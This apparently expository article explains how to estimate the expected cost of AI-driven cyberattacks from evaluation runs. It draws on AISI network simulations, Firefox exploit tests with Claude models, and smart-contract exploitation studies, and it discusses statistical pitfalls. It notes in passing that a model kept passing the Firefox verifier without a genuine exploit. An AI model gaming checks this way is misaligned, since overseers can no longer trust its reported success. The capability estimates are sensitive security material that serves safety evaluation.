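The duration of the winning run can therefore be a fair estimate of elapsed time even when its cost doesn't indicate total spending. If Anthropic had started all thousand OpenBSD runs at once, it would have found the crash flaw as soon as the winning run finished, but the campaign would still have cost up to $20,000. Running searches in parallel requires enough computing capacity, a quick way to check results, and a separate copy of the target for each run, which is easy to make for source code but not for someone else's live network.

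Parallel runs also can't shorten the successful run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time skilled humans need for 78 capture-the-flag challenges and 211 software tasks with the fewest tokens any tested model used to solve each one. Token use rose roughly in line with human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work, though with large variation around this trend. These minimums are hindsight figures, since each comes from the successful run that used the fewest tokens. They help estimate the least time an attack could take but would be misleading as budgets.

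### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, to test whether models can carry out a long attack from start to finish. The network has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the attacker starts with access to the network and must gain full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, or once every 3.3 runs on average, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

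With n = 10 and s = 3, the unbiased estimator gives a 53% chance of success in two runs, 71% in three and 92% in five. It gives 100% for eight runs, because only seven of the ten runs failed, so any eight of them include a success. Eight new runs could still all fail, which would happen about 6% of the time if p were exactly 0.3.

Later models did as well or better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. With only ten runs each, luck could explain part of the difference between three successes and six.

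Small improvements in reliability can greatly reduce the cost of such a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore halve the average number of runs needed per success. Real steps are less uniform, and weaker models tend to get stuck at particular ones.

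AISI gives no price for a Mythos Preview run, but it does for some other models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if DeepSeek had some chance of completing the attack. AISI reports no complete attack by either open-weight model. On average, DeepSeek got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled after step 11.

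An attacker also couldn't save money by making the runs much shorter. AISI found that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. On this evidence, ten runs of 10 million tokens would all fail, even though together they would use as many tokens as one run at the full limit.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might stop an attacker before the tenth attempt. An attacker could instead make one attempt at each of ten companies, but some of their networks would be much harder to attack than others, so a single success rate would not apply to all of them.

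### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of its runs on one task and 1% on another, and each run costs $1. The pooled success rate is 25.5%, which suggests a cost of about $4 per success. But solving the first task costs $2 on average and solving the second costs $100, so the average across the two tasks is $51.

A hundred runs on each task would cost $200 and produce about 51 successes, or roughly $4 per success, but about 50 of those successes would be on the easy task. As in Huang's example, the pooled figure is useful only to someone who doesn't care which tasks the model solves. When difficulty varies, the average of 1/p is always larger than 1 divided by the average p, so an estimate based on the pooled success rate understates the average cost of solving each task.

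The same mistake affects pass@k. If both tasks had a success rate of 25.5%, each would have a 95% chance of being solved at least once in ten runs. With the real rates, the first task is almost certain to be solved and the second has a chance of just under 10%, so the average is 55%. A report that covers several tasks should therefore calculate pass@k for each one before averaging, as Chen and colleagues did.

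Codex's results show how much real tasks can differ in difficulty. It solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them and a hundred would have solved practically all. The paper includes three example problems on which the model's success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%, or about one, six and 200 attempts per success.

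Chen and colleagues also found that the best *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, depends on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. On a single task, the temperature with the highest p would have the highest pass@k for every k, so the best temperature would not change. Over a mixture of tasks, more random output can lower the success rate on easy problems, which a hundred attempts will solve anyway, and raise it on hard ones. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts may therefore understate what it can do with many.

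### How the share of solved tasks grows

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many tasks models could solve with up to 10,000 attempts at each. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

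An attempt by the DeepSeek model cost only $0.0072, and the prices in the paper imply that the set had 300 faults. If every attempt cost the same, and nobody stopped early after a success, the additional solutions became expensive quickly:

| Attempts per fault | Share solved | Total cost | Cost per fault solved | Cost per additional fault solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 | – |
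| 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 | $0.21 |
| 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 | $6.69 |

Stopping at the first success on each fault would have saved some of the $540, but the 132 faults that the model never solved would still have cost about $238. Even so, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the money. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows why the price of one run is a poor way to choose between models.

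Brown and colleagues found that the growth often followed an approximate *power law*. Under this law, once a model has solved most of the tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unsolved share by about the same factor. Models from the Pythia family were among the exceptions and solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

The power law is puzzling because the pass@k formula implies a much faster decline in failure for any one task. Each extra run multiplies the chance that the task remains unsolved by 1 − p, so this chance falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual tasks behave this way. The power law appears only in the average across tasks, because a small share of them have very low success rates.

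For example, suppose that the success rates of many tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of the tasks remain unsolved after 9 runs each, and 1% after 99. The easy tasks are solved in the first few runs, and most of the tasks that remain after k runs have success rates of around 1/k or less.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. The even spread is the case b = 1, and a smaller b means more very hard tasks. If b is 0.3, ten times as many runs only halve the unsolved share. When there are no very hard tasks, the unsolved share no longer follows a power law. In one set of experiments, researchers tried to get models to answer harmful requests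 that they were trained to refuse. Llama 3 8B eventually answered every request, and its unsolved share fell faster than any power law.

The average number of runs needed to solve a task equals the sum of the shares of tasks still unsolved after 0, 1, 2, 3 runs and so on. With an even spread of success rates, this sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. The sum also grows without limit for any other spread with b at 1 or less. A real test has a finite number of tasks, so its average is finite if the model has some chance on every one, but the few hardest tasks can account for most of the spending. An evaluator who makes ten or twenty runs per task will learn very little about those hardest tasks.

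### How far the curves can be extrapolated

An attacker may be able to afford far more runs than an evaluator has made, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k for k larger than their number of runs. The unbiased estimator can't do this because it relies on choosing k runs from those already made. A common alternative is to plot the estimates for small k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it.

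Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method often fails badly and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same runs, so their errors are related, and the power law may not begin until k is larger than any value in the data. The paper's own method assumes that success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the distribution to the number of successes and failures on each task and calculates pass@k from the result. It also gives more runs to the tasks with the fewest successes, because hard tasks largely determine pass@k when k is large.

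They tested the forecasts against data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Using an average of between one and a hundred attempts per problem, they predicted pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000 more accurately than the older methods did.

This is useful evidence that an evaluator can extrapolate by a factor of ten or more, but only for a group of tasks. The method estimates how many tasks the model would solve within 1,000 runs, but it can't reliably identify which ones. It also depends on the beta distribution describing the hardest tasks well. If a task has a success rate of one in a million, the model will usually fail all of 10,000 runs, just as it would on a task it can never solve, but ten million runs would almost certainly include a success. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000, so they could not test forecasts that depend on such rates.

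The method also requires independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to attackers who learn from their failures. Attempts within one run can also fail to be independent because the model repeats its mistakes. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers during a run, the first three or four submissions gave 90% of the benefit on three of the five main tests. Most failed runs on those tests ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. Treating each submission as independent would have led to a prediction of continuing gains.

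Forecasts can also be wrong by a large factor and still count as good in this field. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how likely models were to give harmful information in response to the most effective of many prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer about a danger that small tests miss, but it is very imprecise for a cost estimate, because the expected cost per success is c/p. If the forecast cost is $1,000, a tenfold error in p means that the true cost could be anywhere from $100 to $10,000.

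All these methods extrapolate the number of attempts, not their length. A thousand short runs provide little information about an attack like The Last Ones, which no model has finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI lists predicting expensive long runs from cheaper ones as an open question and is developing methods to do it.

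## Estimating a low success rate

In early 2026 Anthropic worked with Mozilla, the developer of the web browser Firefox, to look for security flaws in the browser using its model Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of whether the model could turn those flaws into working exploits. To pass, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker would. The model passed twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. The estimated expected cost per success is therefore about $2,000, but an estimate based on two successes can easily be several times too high or too low.

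The same researchers report about 350 runs in a companion article, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026). The success rate was thus about 0.6%, and each run cost about $11 on average.

Neither exploit would have worked on an ordinary copy of Firefox. The test environment left out some of the browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do after breaking into one part of the browser. Breaking into a Firefox user's computer would also require a way out of the sandbox, so $2,000 is the price of only one component of such an attack.

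### What two successes reveal

Suppose Anthropic had repeated the whole $4,000 experiment many times. Some repeats would have produced no exploits and others four or five. If successes are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average number per experiment is m, the probability of exactly s successes is:

e^(−m) × m^s ÷ s!

An exact 95% interval for m excludes values that would make the observed result too unlikely. If m were below 0.242, the chance of two or more successes would be less than 2.5%, and if m were above 7.22, the chance of two or fewer would also be less than 2.5%. Dividing $4,000 by these limits gives an interval for the expected cost per success of about $550 to $16,500. The 95% means that if evaluators calculated such intervals for many experiments, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

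Ben Asher and colleagues conclude from the experiment that finding a flaw is "an order of magnitude cheaper" than building an exploit for it. They don't publish a cost per flaw found, but a tenth of the $2,000 exploit cost would be $200. If finding a flaw does cost $200, then an exploit could cost from about three to about eighty times as much, based on the interval. The evidence that exploits cost more is fairly good, but the factor of ten is little more than a guess.

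A count this small is also very sensitive to mistakes by the verifier. If one of the two successes had been false, the estimated cost would have doubled to $4,000. Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen their verifier several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit. They then examined one of the successful exploits in detail to confirm that it was genuine.

### The rerun with Mythos Preview

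After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic turned the experiment into a standard test and used it on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model's announcement, describes the model's abilities and risks and explains the test procedure. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, sorted into 50 categories. Anthropic makes five runs starting from each category, for a total of 250. This test also leaves out the sandbox.

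Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 runs and gained partial control in 29 more. Counting only the working exploits, its success rate was 72%, or one success for every 1.4 runs. *Firefox 147*, an independent summary of the test, reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of 250 runs (0.8%), close to its earlier result. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of the rerun, but even if each Mythos Preview run cost ten times as much as an average Opus 4.6 run in the first experiment, a success would have cost about $160.

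With so many successes, the 95% interval for the success rate is narrow, about 66% to 78%, but it applies only to this collection of flaws. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever category the run had started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*. Each success then took about 23 runs, roughly 16 times as many as before.

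Estimating what an exploit for the next version of Firefox would cost therefore requires knowing how often a version contains flaws as easy to exploit as those two. The 181 successes provide almost no information about that, because most of them came from exploiting the same two flaws. If the number of such flaws per version followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, about 14% of versions would contain none.

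Failures can also share a cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, scored higher once Anthropic had removed the two flaws. After reading a few of its runs, Anthropic suspected that the model had identified the two flaws as promising and spent its effort on them without success. Without them, it explored the other flaws more deeply. A hundred failures with a shared cause are much weaker evidence of inability than a hundred independent ones.

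The test has remained in use. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did substantially better on it than Claude Opus 5.

### Few successes, or none

The Poisson calculation works for any number of successes. The last two columns of the table below give the multipliers that convert the observed cost per success into the ends of the 95% interval.

| Successes | Low end | High end |
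|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

The OpenBSD campaign's one success for $20,000 is compatible with an expected cost of roughly $3,600 to $790,000. The upper end is so high because a single success may have been luck. If the expected cost were $790,000, one in forty $20,000 campaigns would still succeed.

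The table also shows that an evaluator needs ten successes to estimate the cost to within about a factor of two. For Opus 4.6 and Firefox, that would cost about $20,000 if the estimate of $2,000 per success is right. Estimating the cost to within 20% takes about a hundred successes.

A search with no successes has no observed cost per success, but it still provides a lower limit on the expected cost. Suppose an evaluator has spent S and the expected cost per success is C. The average number of successes for that spending is S/C, so the chance of having none is e^(−S/C), which falls below 5% when S/C is more than about 3. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that C is above about S/3. The equivalent for success rates, known as the rule of three, is that the success rate p is probably below 3/n after n failed runs.

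Ben Asher and colleagues repeated the first Firefox experiment with five other Claude models, and none of them produced an exploit. They don't state the number of runs, but if each model received the same $4,000 as Opus 4.6, its expected cost per success would be above about $1,300. That limit is lower than the $2,000 estimated for Opus 4.6, so the result doesn't prove that any one of these models was worse. Even if all six models were equally good, both successes would come from the same model one time in six.

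To show with 95% confidence that a success costs more than $100,000, an evaluator must spend about $300,000 and see no success. When there are very few runs, 3/n is too rough, and the exact upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). McFadyen and colleagues could observe five runs on each of their cyber tasks, and five failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 45%.

All these intervals measure only the effect of chance on one set of runs. They don't account for a better scaffold, a more skilful prompt or a higher run limit, any of which might produce a success after a long series of failures.

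### Stopping at the first success

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator decided beforehand how much to spend. In practice many people stop searching when they find what they are looking for. If the first success comes on run N, the obvious estimate of p is 1/N, but this is too high on average:

average of 1/N = p × ln(1/p) ÷ (1 − p)

When p is 0.01, the average estimate is 0.0465, or about 4.65 times the true value. A few lucky searches cause much of the error. One search in a hundred succeeds on its first run, and the searcher then estimates p as 1. These searches alone add 0.01 to the average, which equals the true value.

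Total spending has no such bias, because N is 1/p on average, so the search costs c/p on average. N can be right on average even when 1/N is not. For example, if one search succeeds on run 1 and another on run 199, they take 100 runs on average, which suggests a success rate of 1%, but the average of 1/N is about 50%.

An unbiased estimate can still be poor. Most searchers who report their total spending will report less than the expected cost, and a few will report several times that cost.

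Stopping at the first success also changes the interval slightly. If Anthropic had planned to stop its OpenBSD campaign at the first serious flaw and had spent $20,000 by then, the interval would run from about $5,400 to $790,000. The low end is higher than the $3,600 above because the campaign could not have found a second serious flaw. If the expected cost were very low, the campaign would probably have found the first one before spending $20,000.

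To estimate p itself without bias, an evaluator can choose a number r of at least 2, continue until the r-th success, and use a correction that the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1945:

estimate of p = (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

Here N is the total number of runs. The search ends on a success, so the last run is certain to be one, and Haldane's formula leaves it out of both counts. The proof is short for r = 2. The second success comes on run N with probability (N − 1) × p² × (1 − p)^(N − 2). Multiplying this by the estimate, 1/(N − 1), gives p² × (1 − p)^(N − 2), and these terms sum to exactly p over all possible values of N.

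Suppose Anthropic had planned to stop the Firefox experiment at the second exploit and had reached it on run 350. The corrected success rate would be 1/349, or about 0.29%, half the uncorrected 0.57%. The estimated cost per success should stay at $2,000, because total spending divided by r is already unbiased. Dividing the cost of a run by Haldane's estimate would give about $4,000, twice as much.

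If the evaluator instead fixes the number of runs in advance, the share of successful runs is an unbiased estimate of p, but spending divided by successes is a biased estimate of the cost and is undefined if every run fails. A report should therefore state whether the evaluators stopped because they had succeeded or because they had completed a planned number of runs.

### Publishing only the successes

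Reports can be badly misleading even if each one includes all of its failed runs. Suppose p is 0.001 and many teams attempt the same task, each stopping at its first success or after 100 runs. About 9.5% of the teams succeed, and these take about 50 runs on average. If the other teams publish nothing, readers will think that a success takes about 50 runs, when the true average is 1,000.

The average is about 50 because, when p is this small, the first success is almost equally likely to come on any of the hundred runs. The published number therefore depends on when teams give up and hardly at all on how difficult the task is:

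| Success rate of one run | True average runs per success | Share of teams that succeed | Average runs in published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Nearly all | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% | 50 |

A reader of the published reports could not distinguish a task that takes 1,000 runs from one that takes 10,000. The error disappears if every team publishes, including those that fail. When p is 0.001, the average team makes about 95 runs and 9.5% of teams succeed, so dividing 95 by 9.5% gives the correct expected cost of 1,000 runs per success.

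Each successful team in this example can honestly publish the cost of its whole campaign, with no hindsight cost involved, but the published costs leave out what the other teams spent. A single company can produce the same effect by trying many targets and writing only about the ones where its model succeeded, or, in a slightly different way, by choosing the best of several set-ups. Ben Asher and colleagues did better by reporting that five other models had failed, though their report would have been much more useful if it had given the number of runs for each.

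### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

An evaluator who sees no successes can try to estimate p indirectly. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for this, the *milestone method* and *expert best-of-N*. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that they usually underestimate models' capabilities.

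The milestone method divides a task into steps that the model must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator measures the success rate of each step separately, starting the model from a point at which the earlier steps are already complete, and then multiplies the results:

p = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Here p₂ is the chance of completing step 2 after completing step 1, and so on. A test of a later step can start from a human-written solution to the earlier steps or, as in the tests by Højmark and colleagues, from one of the model's own successful attempts at them.

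Suppose a task has two steps and the model completes each one time in twenty, so its success rate for the whole task is 1 in 400. If an evaluator makes 100 complete runs, there is a 78% chance that none succeeds, and only about five will reach the second step. If the evaluator instead attempts each step separately 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each, at a similar total cost if the steps are equally long. The standard deviation of the estimated overall success rate falls from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.16, a large improvement when the true rate is 0.25%.

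Højmark and colleagues tried this on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks included writing short programs, analysing a spreadsheet and following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs for each milestone.

They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. The milestone estimates then agreed well with the observed success rates, and only one of the ten observed rates fell outside the method's confidence interval. Under outcome grading, only the final answer mattered. All ten milestone estimates were then too low, and seven observed rates fell outside their intervals. Some of these misses were tiny. In one case the observed rate was 76% and the interval ended at 75.3%, a difference too small to be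 meaningful when the observed rate comes from 100 runs. Others were large. The model finished the puzzle trail in 79% of its runs, but the milestone estimate was 39%.

The estimates are too low because the method counts only one route to the goal. A model may complete the steps in another order, skip one, or guess an intermediate answer. In one problem, a milestone was in kilometres per hour, but the model did the calculation in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depended closely on each other, which favoured the method. They expect larger errors on complex tasks with many sensible starting points, such as repairing a big program. An attacker also cares about the final result and has no reason to follow the evaluator's plan.

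The starting points can make the estimate too low or too high. On the hardest task, editing and running a small program, only seven of the 100 attempts at the first milestone succeeded, and those seven solutions were poor. Later attempts that built on them did badly, and the overall estimate was 0.1%, compared with an observed 1% under the strict rule. When the second step started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, which was too high.

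Milestone success rates can also help estimate the cost for an attacker who can save progress. In the two-step example, suppose each attempt at a step costs $0.50. An attacker who must start again after every failure will spend about $210 per success. One who can save a copy of the work after step 1, and can tell that it is correct, will need about 20 attempts at each step and spend only about $20. Saving progress this way is usually possible only on a copy of the target that the attacker controls.

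### Help from an expert

In expert best-of-N, a human helps the model to finish a task that it rarely or never finishes alone, and the evaluator then reduces the estimated success rate to allow for the help. Whenever it is the model's turn to act, it proposes N possible actions. The evaluator ranks them by how probable the model considered them, and the expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. If the pick is number i on the list, the evaluator multiplies the estimate by:

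1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))

This factor is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factors for all possible positions add up to 1, so they can serve as advance guesses at how likely each position is to hold the useful action. Picking an action from further down the list counts as more help.

Højmark and colleagues used 16 proposals at each turn and three assisted runs per task. Under outcome grading, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the observed success rates. The table shows the results for four tasks as the number of runs needed for a success. The larger figures are approximate because the published rates are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point.

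| Task | Runs per success, from 100 complete runs | Milestone method | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and running a small program | 33 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Following a trail of puzzles | 1.3 | 2.6 | 250 |
| Calculating quantities of a gas | 1.1 | 1.8 | 500 |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 1.04 | 1.05 | 250 |

The discount can make the estimated success rate far too low, as the last row shows. The model almost always succeeded at repeated doubling, so it hardly needed an expert. Yet each pick at least halves the estimate, even when all 16 proposals are equally good. Eight first choices in a row give (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, which is the estimate Højmark and colleagues obtained.

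The correct factor comes from the theory of *importance sampling*. An evaluator can make a rare event more common, as the expert does here, and still estimate its true probability by multiplying each result by the ratio of its probability without the help to its probability with it. When nearly every proposal would make progress, the correct weight is close to 1. No fixed adjustment can repair the estimates afterwards, because two tasks can have the same estimate and very different success rates. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a line of text, could make its estimate match that of a hard task.

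A more natural approach is to have the expert count how many of the proposals would make progress. If 12 of 16 would, the factor for that turn is 0.75. This removes the automatic penalty, but it assumes the model could never recover from the other four. That assumption is increasingly doubtful as models get better at correcting their mistakes.

If the estimated success rate is too low, the expected cost per success will be too high by the same factor. An evaluator would have overestimated the cost about thirtyfold by relying on milestones for the small programming task, and more than four hundredfold by relying on expert best-of-N for the gas calculation. In a safety evaluation, overestimating the cost is more dangerous than underestimating it, because an attack may look unaffordable when it is not.

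The tests provide limited evidence about rare successes. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more under outcome grading, and evaluators don't need special methods to estimate rates that high. On the one hard task, where the model succeeded in only three of 100 runs, expert best-of-N was wrong by a factor of about four, much less than on most of the easy tasks. But one task with three successes is weak evidence that the method is accurate when success is rare.

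### Newer methods for rare successes

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow methods used to simulate rare physical events, such as *weighted ensemble sampling*. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to text. The method starts many responses at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

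Suppose that 5 of 100 unfinished responses look promising. Each response starts with a weight of 1%. The evaluator might continue 50 copies drawn from the promising group, each with a weight of 0.1%, and 50 drawn from the rest, each with a weight of 1.9%. If three of the promising copies produce the event and none of the others does, the estimate is 0.3%.

Unlike the milestone method, weighted ensemble sampling doesn't require the model to follow a particular route. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but a bad grouping can waste a lot of effort. In their main example, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activity early on and a toxicity score later, was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than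 half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient.

Even with the best grouping, the estimates had a standard deviation about 1.6 times the true probability, so a single estimate could be far off. Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests, but all their experiments used fairly short text. To use the method on a cyberattack, an evaluator would have to copy both the model's unfinished work and the state of every machine it had touched. That is possible in a sealed test environment, though expensive for a big network.

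Importance sampling can achieve much larger gains. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train an altered copy of a model to produce the rare event more often. They sample from the copy and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If an output that shows the event is 10,000 times as likely under the copy, it counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. Some earlier methods needed examples of the event to get started, which are unavailable if nobody has ever seen one. Yang and colleagues avoid this need by training the copy on a substitute signal that gives partial credit.

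They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million that depended on particular tokens in the output, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. Its estimates are still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller of the two models, 95% of estimates for such rare events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average.

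The models in these tests were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The method would be hard to apply to long runs, because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and small differences accumulate. If the copy made each token 1% more likely, an output of 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000 times as likely under the copy, and a run by a cyber agent can use tens of millions of tokens. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

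For most agent tests, evaluators still have to make complete runs and count the successes, but they can choose how to divide the runs among tasks. Kazdan and colleagues worked out an ideal allocation for a simplified version of their forecasting problem. To predict the result of k attempts at each task, evaluators should give the most runs to tasks with a success rate near 1/(2k), which is about one in 2,000 for a forecast of 1,000 attempts. Evaluators don't know the rates beforehand, so in practice they give each new run to the task that looks hardest so far. In simulations, this helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones. With real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the benefit of the allocation from that of their improved forecasting formula.

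## Choosing the target, the set-up and the example

An evaluator can count every run, successful or not, and still report a cost that depends on hindsight. The evaluator may have tested only targets known to contain a flaw, chosen the scaffold after seeing which one did best, or published only the most striking result.

### Contracts known to be vulnerable

A study of *smart contracts* shows how much the choice of target can matter. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, a public record of transactions kept by many computers. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on a successful attack. With support from Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In the test, AI models attacked only simulated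 copies.

Ten models each made eight runs on each of 405 contracts. Together they exploited 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Xiao and colleagues warn that they can't calculate a profit from these results because they chose contracts already known to be vulnerable. An attacker without such a list must also pay for runs on contracts that aren't vulnerable.

Suppose that a share v of contracts contain an exploitable flaw, and that a run on one of those succeeds with probability p. A run on a contract picked at random then succeeds with probability v × p, so:

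expected cost per success = c ÷ (v × p)

In SCONE-bench, v is 1 because the researchers chose only vulnerable contracts. If a run costs $1.22 and succeeds half the time on vulnerable contracts, each exploit costs $2.44 on average. If only one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, the average rises to $2,440.

### A search among contracts with no known flaw

Xiao and colleagues also ran a search that didn't start from known flaws. They took the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept those that issued a standard type of token, had traded recently, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of the 2,849 contracts that remained.

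The runs cost $1.22 each on average and $3,476 in total, and the model found and exploited two flaws. On average, each flaw therefore cost $1,738 and brought in $1,847 in simulated money, a profit of $109. Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable autonomous attacks are technically feasible.

That search made a profit, but two successes are too few to show that the next search would. The 95% interval for the cost per flaw, calculated in the same way as for the Firefox exploits, is about $480 to $14,350. With revenue of $1,847 per flaw, an attacker would gain about $1,370 on each one at the low end and lose about $12,500 at the high end. Even if such searches find two flaws on average, about 41% will find one or none. A single flaw would not have covered the cost of this search, since the more valuable of the two brought in only about $2,500.

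Revenue is even harder to estimate than cost. Real attackers exploited some SCONE-bench contracts only after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have been remembering those attacks. The models exploited 19 of these contracts for up to $4.6 million in total, and two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money. When a few large exploits make up most of the revenue, a sample of two finds will usually miss them and give an average that is too low. The largest exploit was worth $3.5 million to Claude Opus 4.5, enough to pay for about a thousand searches like GPT-5's. An attacker could therefore lose money on most searches and still profit in the long run. But the test includes that contract only because someone had already exploited it, and nobody knows how often a new search would find another like it.

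Competition also affects revenue. Four days after the discovery of the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the same contracts and exploited the same two flaws. This suggests that the models find such flaws fairly reliably and that the cost is high mainly because the flaws are rare. Xiao and colleagues regard their cost as a rough upper bound because an attacker could use the contracts' code and history to skip those unlikely to be exploitable. A filter that discarded 90% of the contracts and kept both flaws would cut the cost per flaw to about $174. If it lost one of the two, the cost would be about $348, still a fifth of the original. But the attacker would have to design the filter without knowing where the flaws were, so adjusting it until it kept these two would be another use of hindsight.

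Xiao and colleagues also expect costs to fall because models are becoming more efficient, but their evidence is weaker. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. They infer that the same budget now buys about 3.4 times as many exploits. But this median covers only successful runs, so it reflects hindsight cost. Nearly all of GPT-5's $3,476 went on runs that produced nothing, so the total would fall by a similar factor only if those runs also became shorter.

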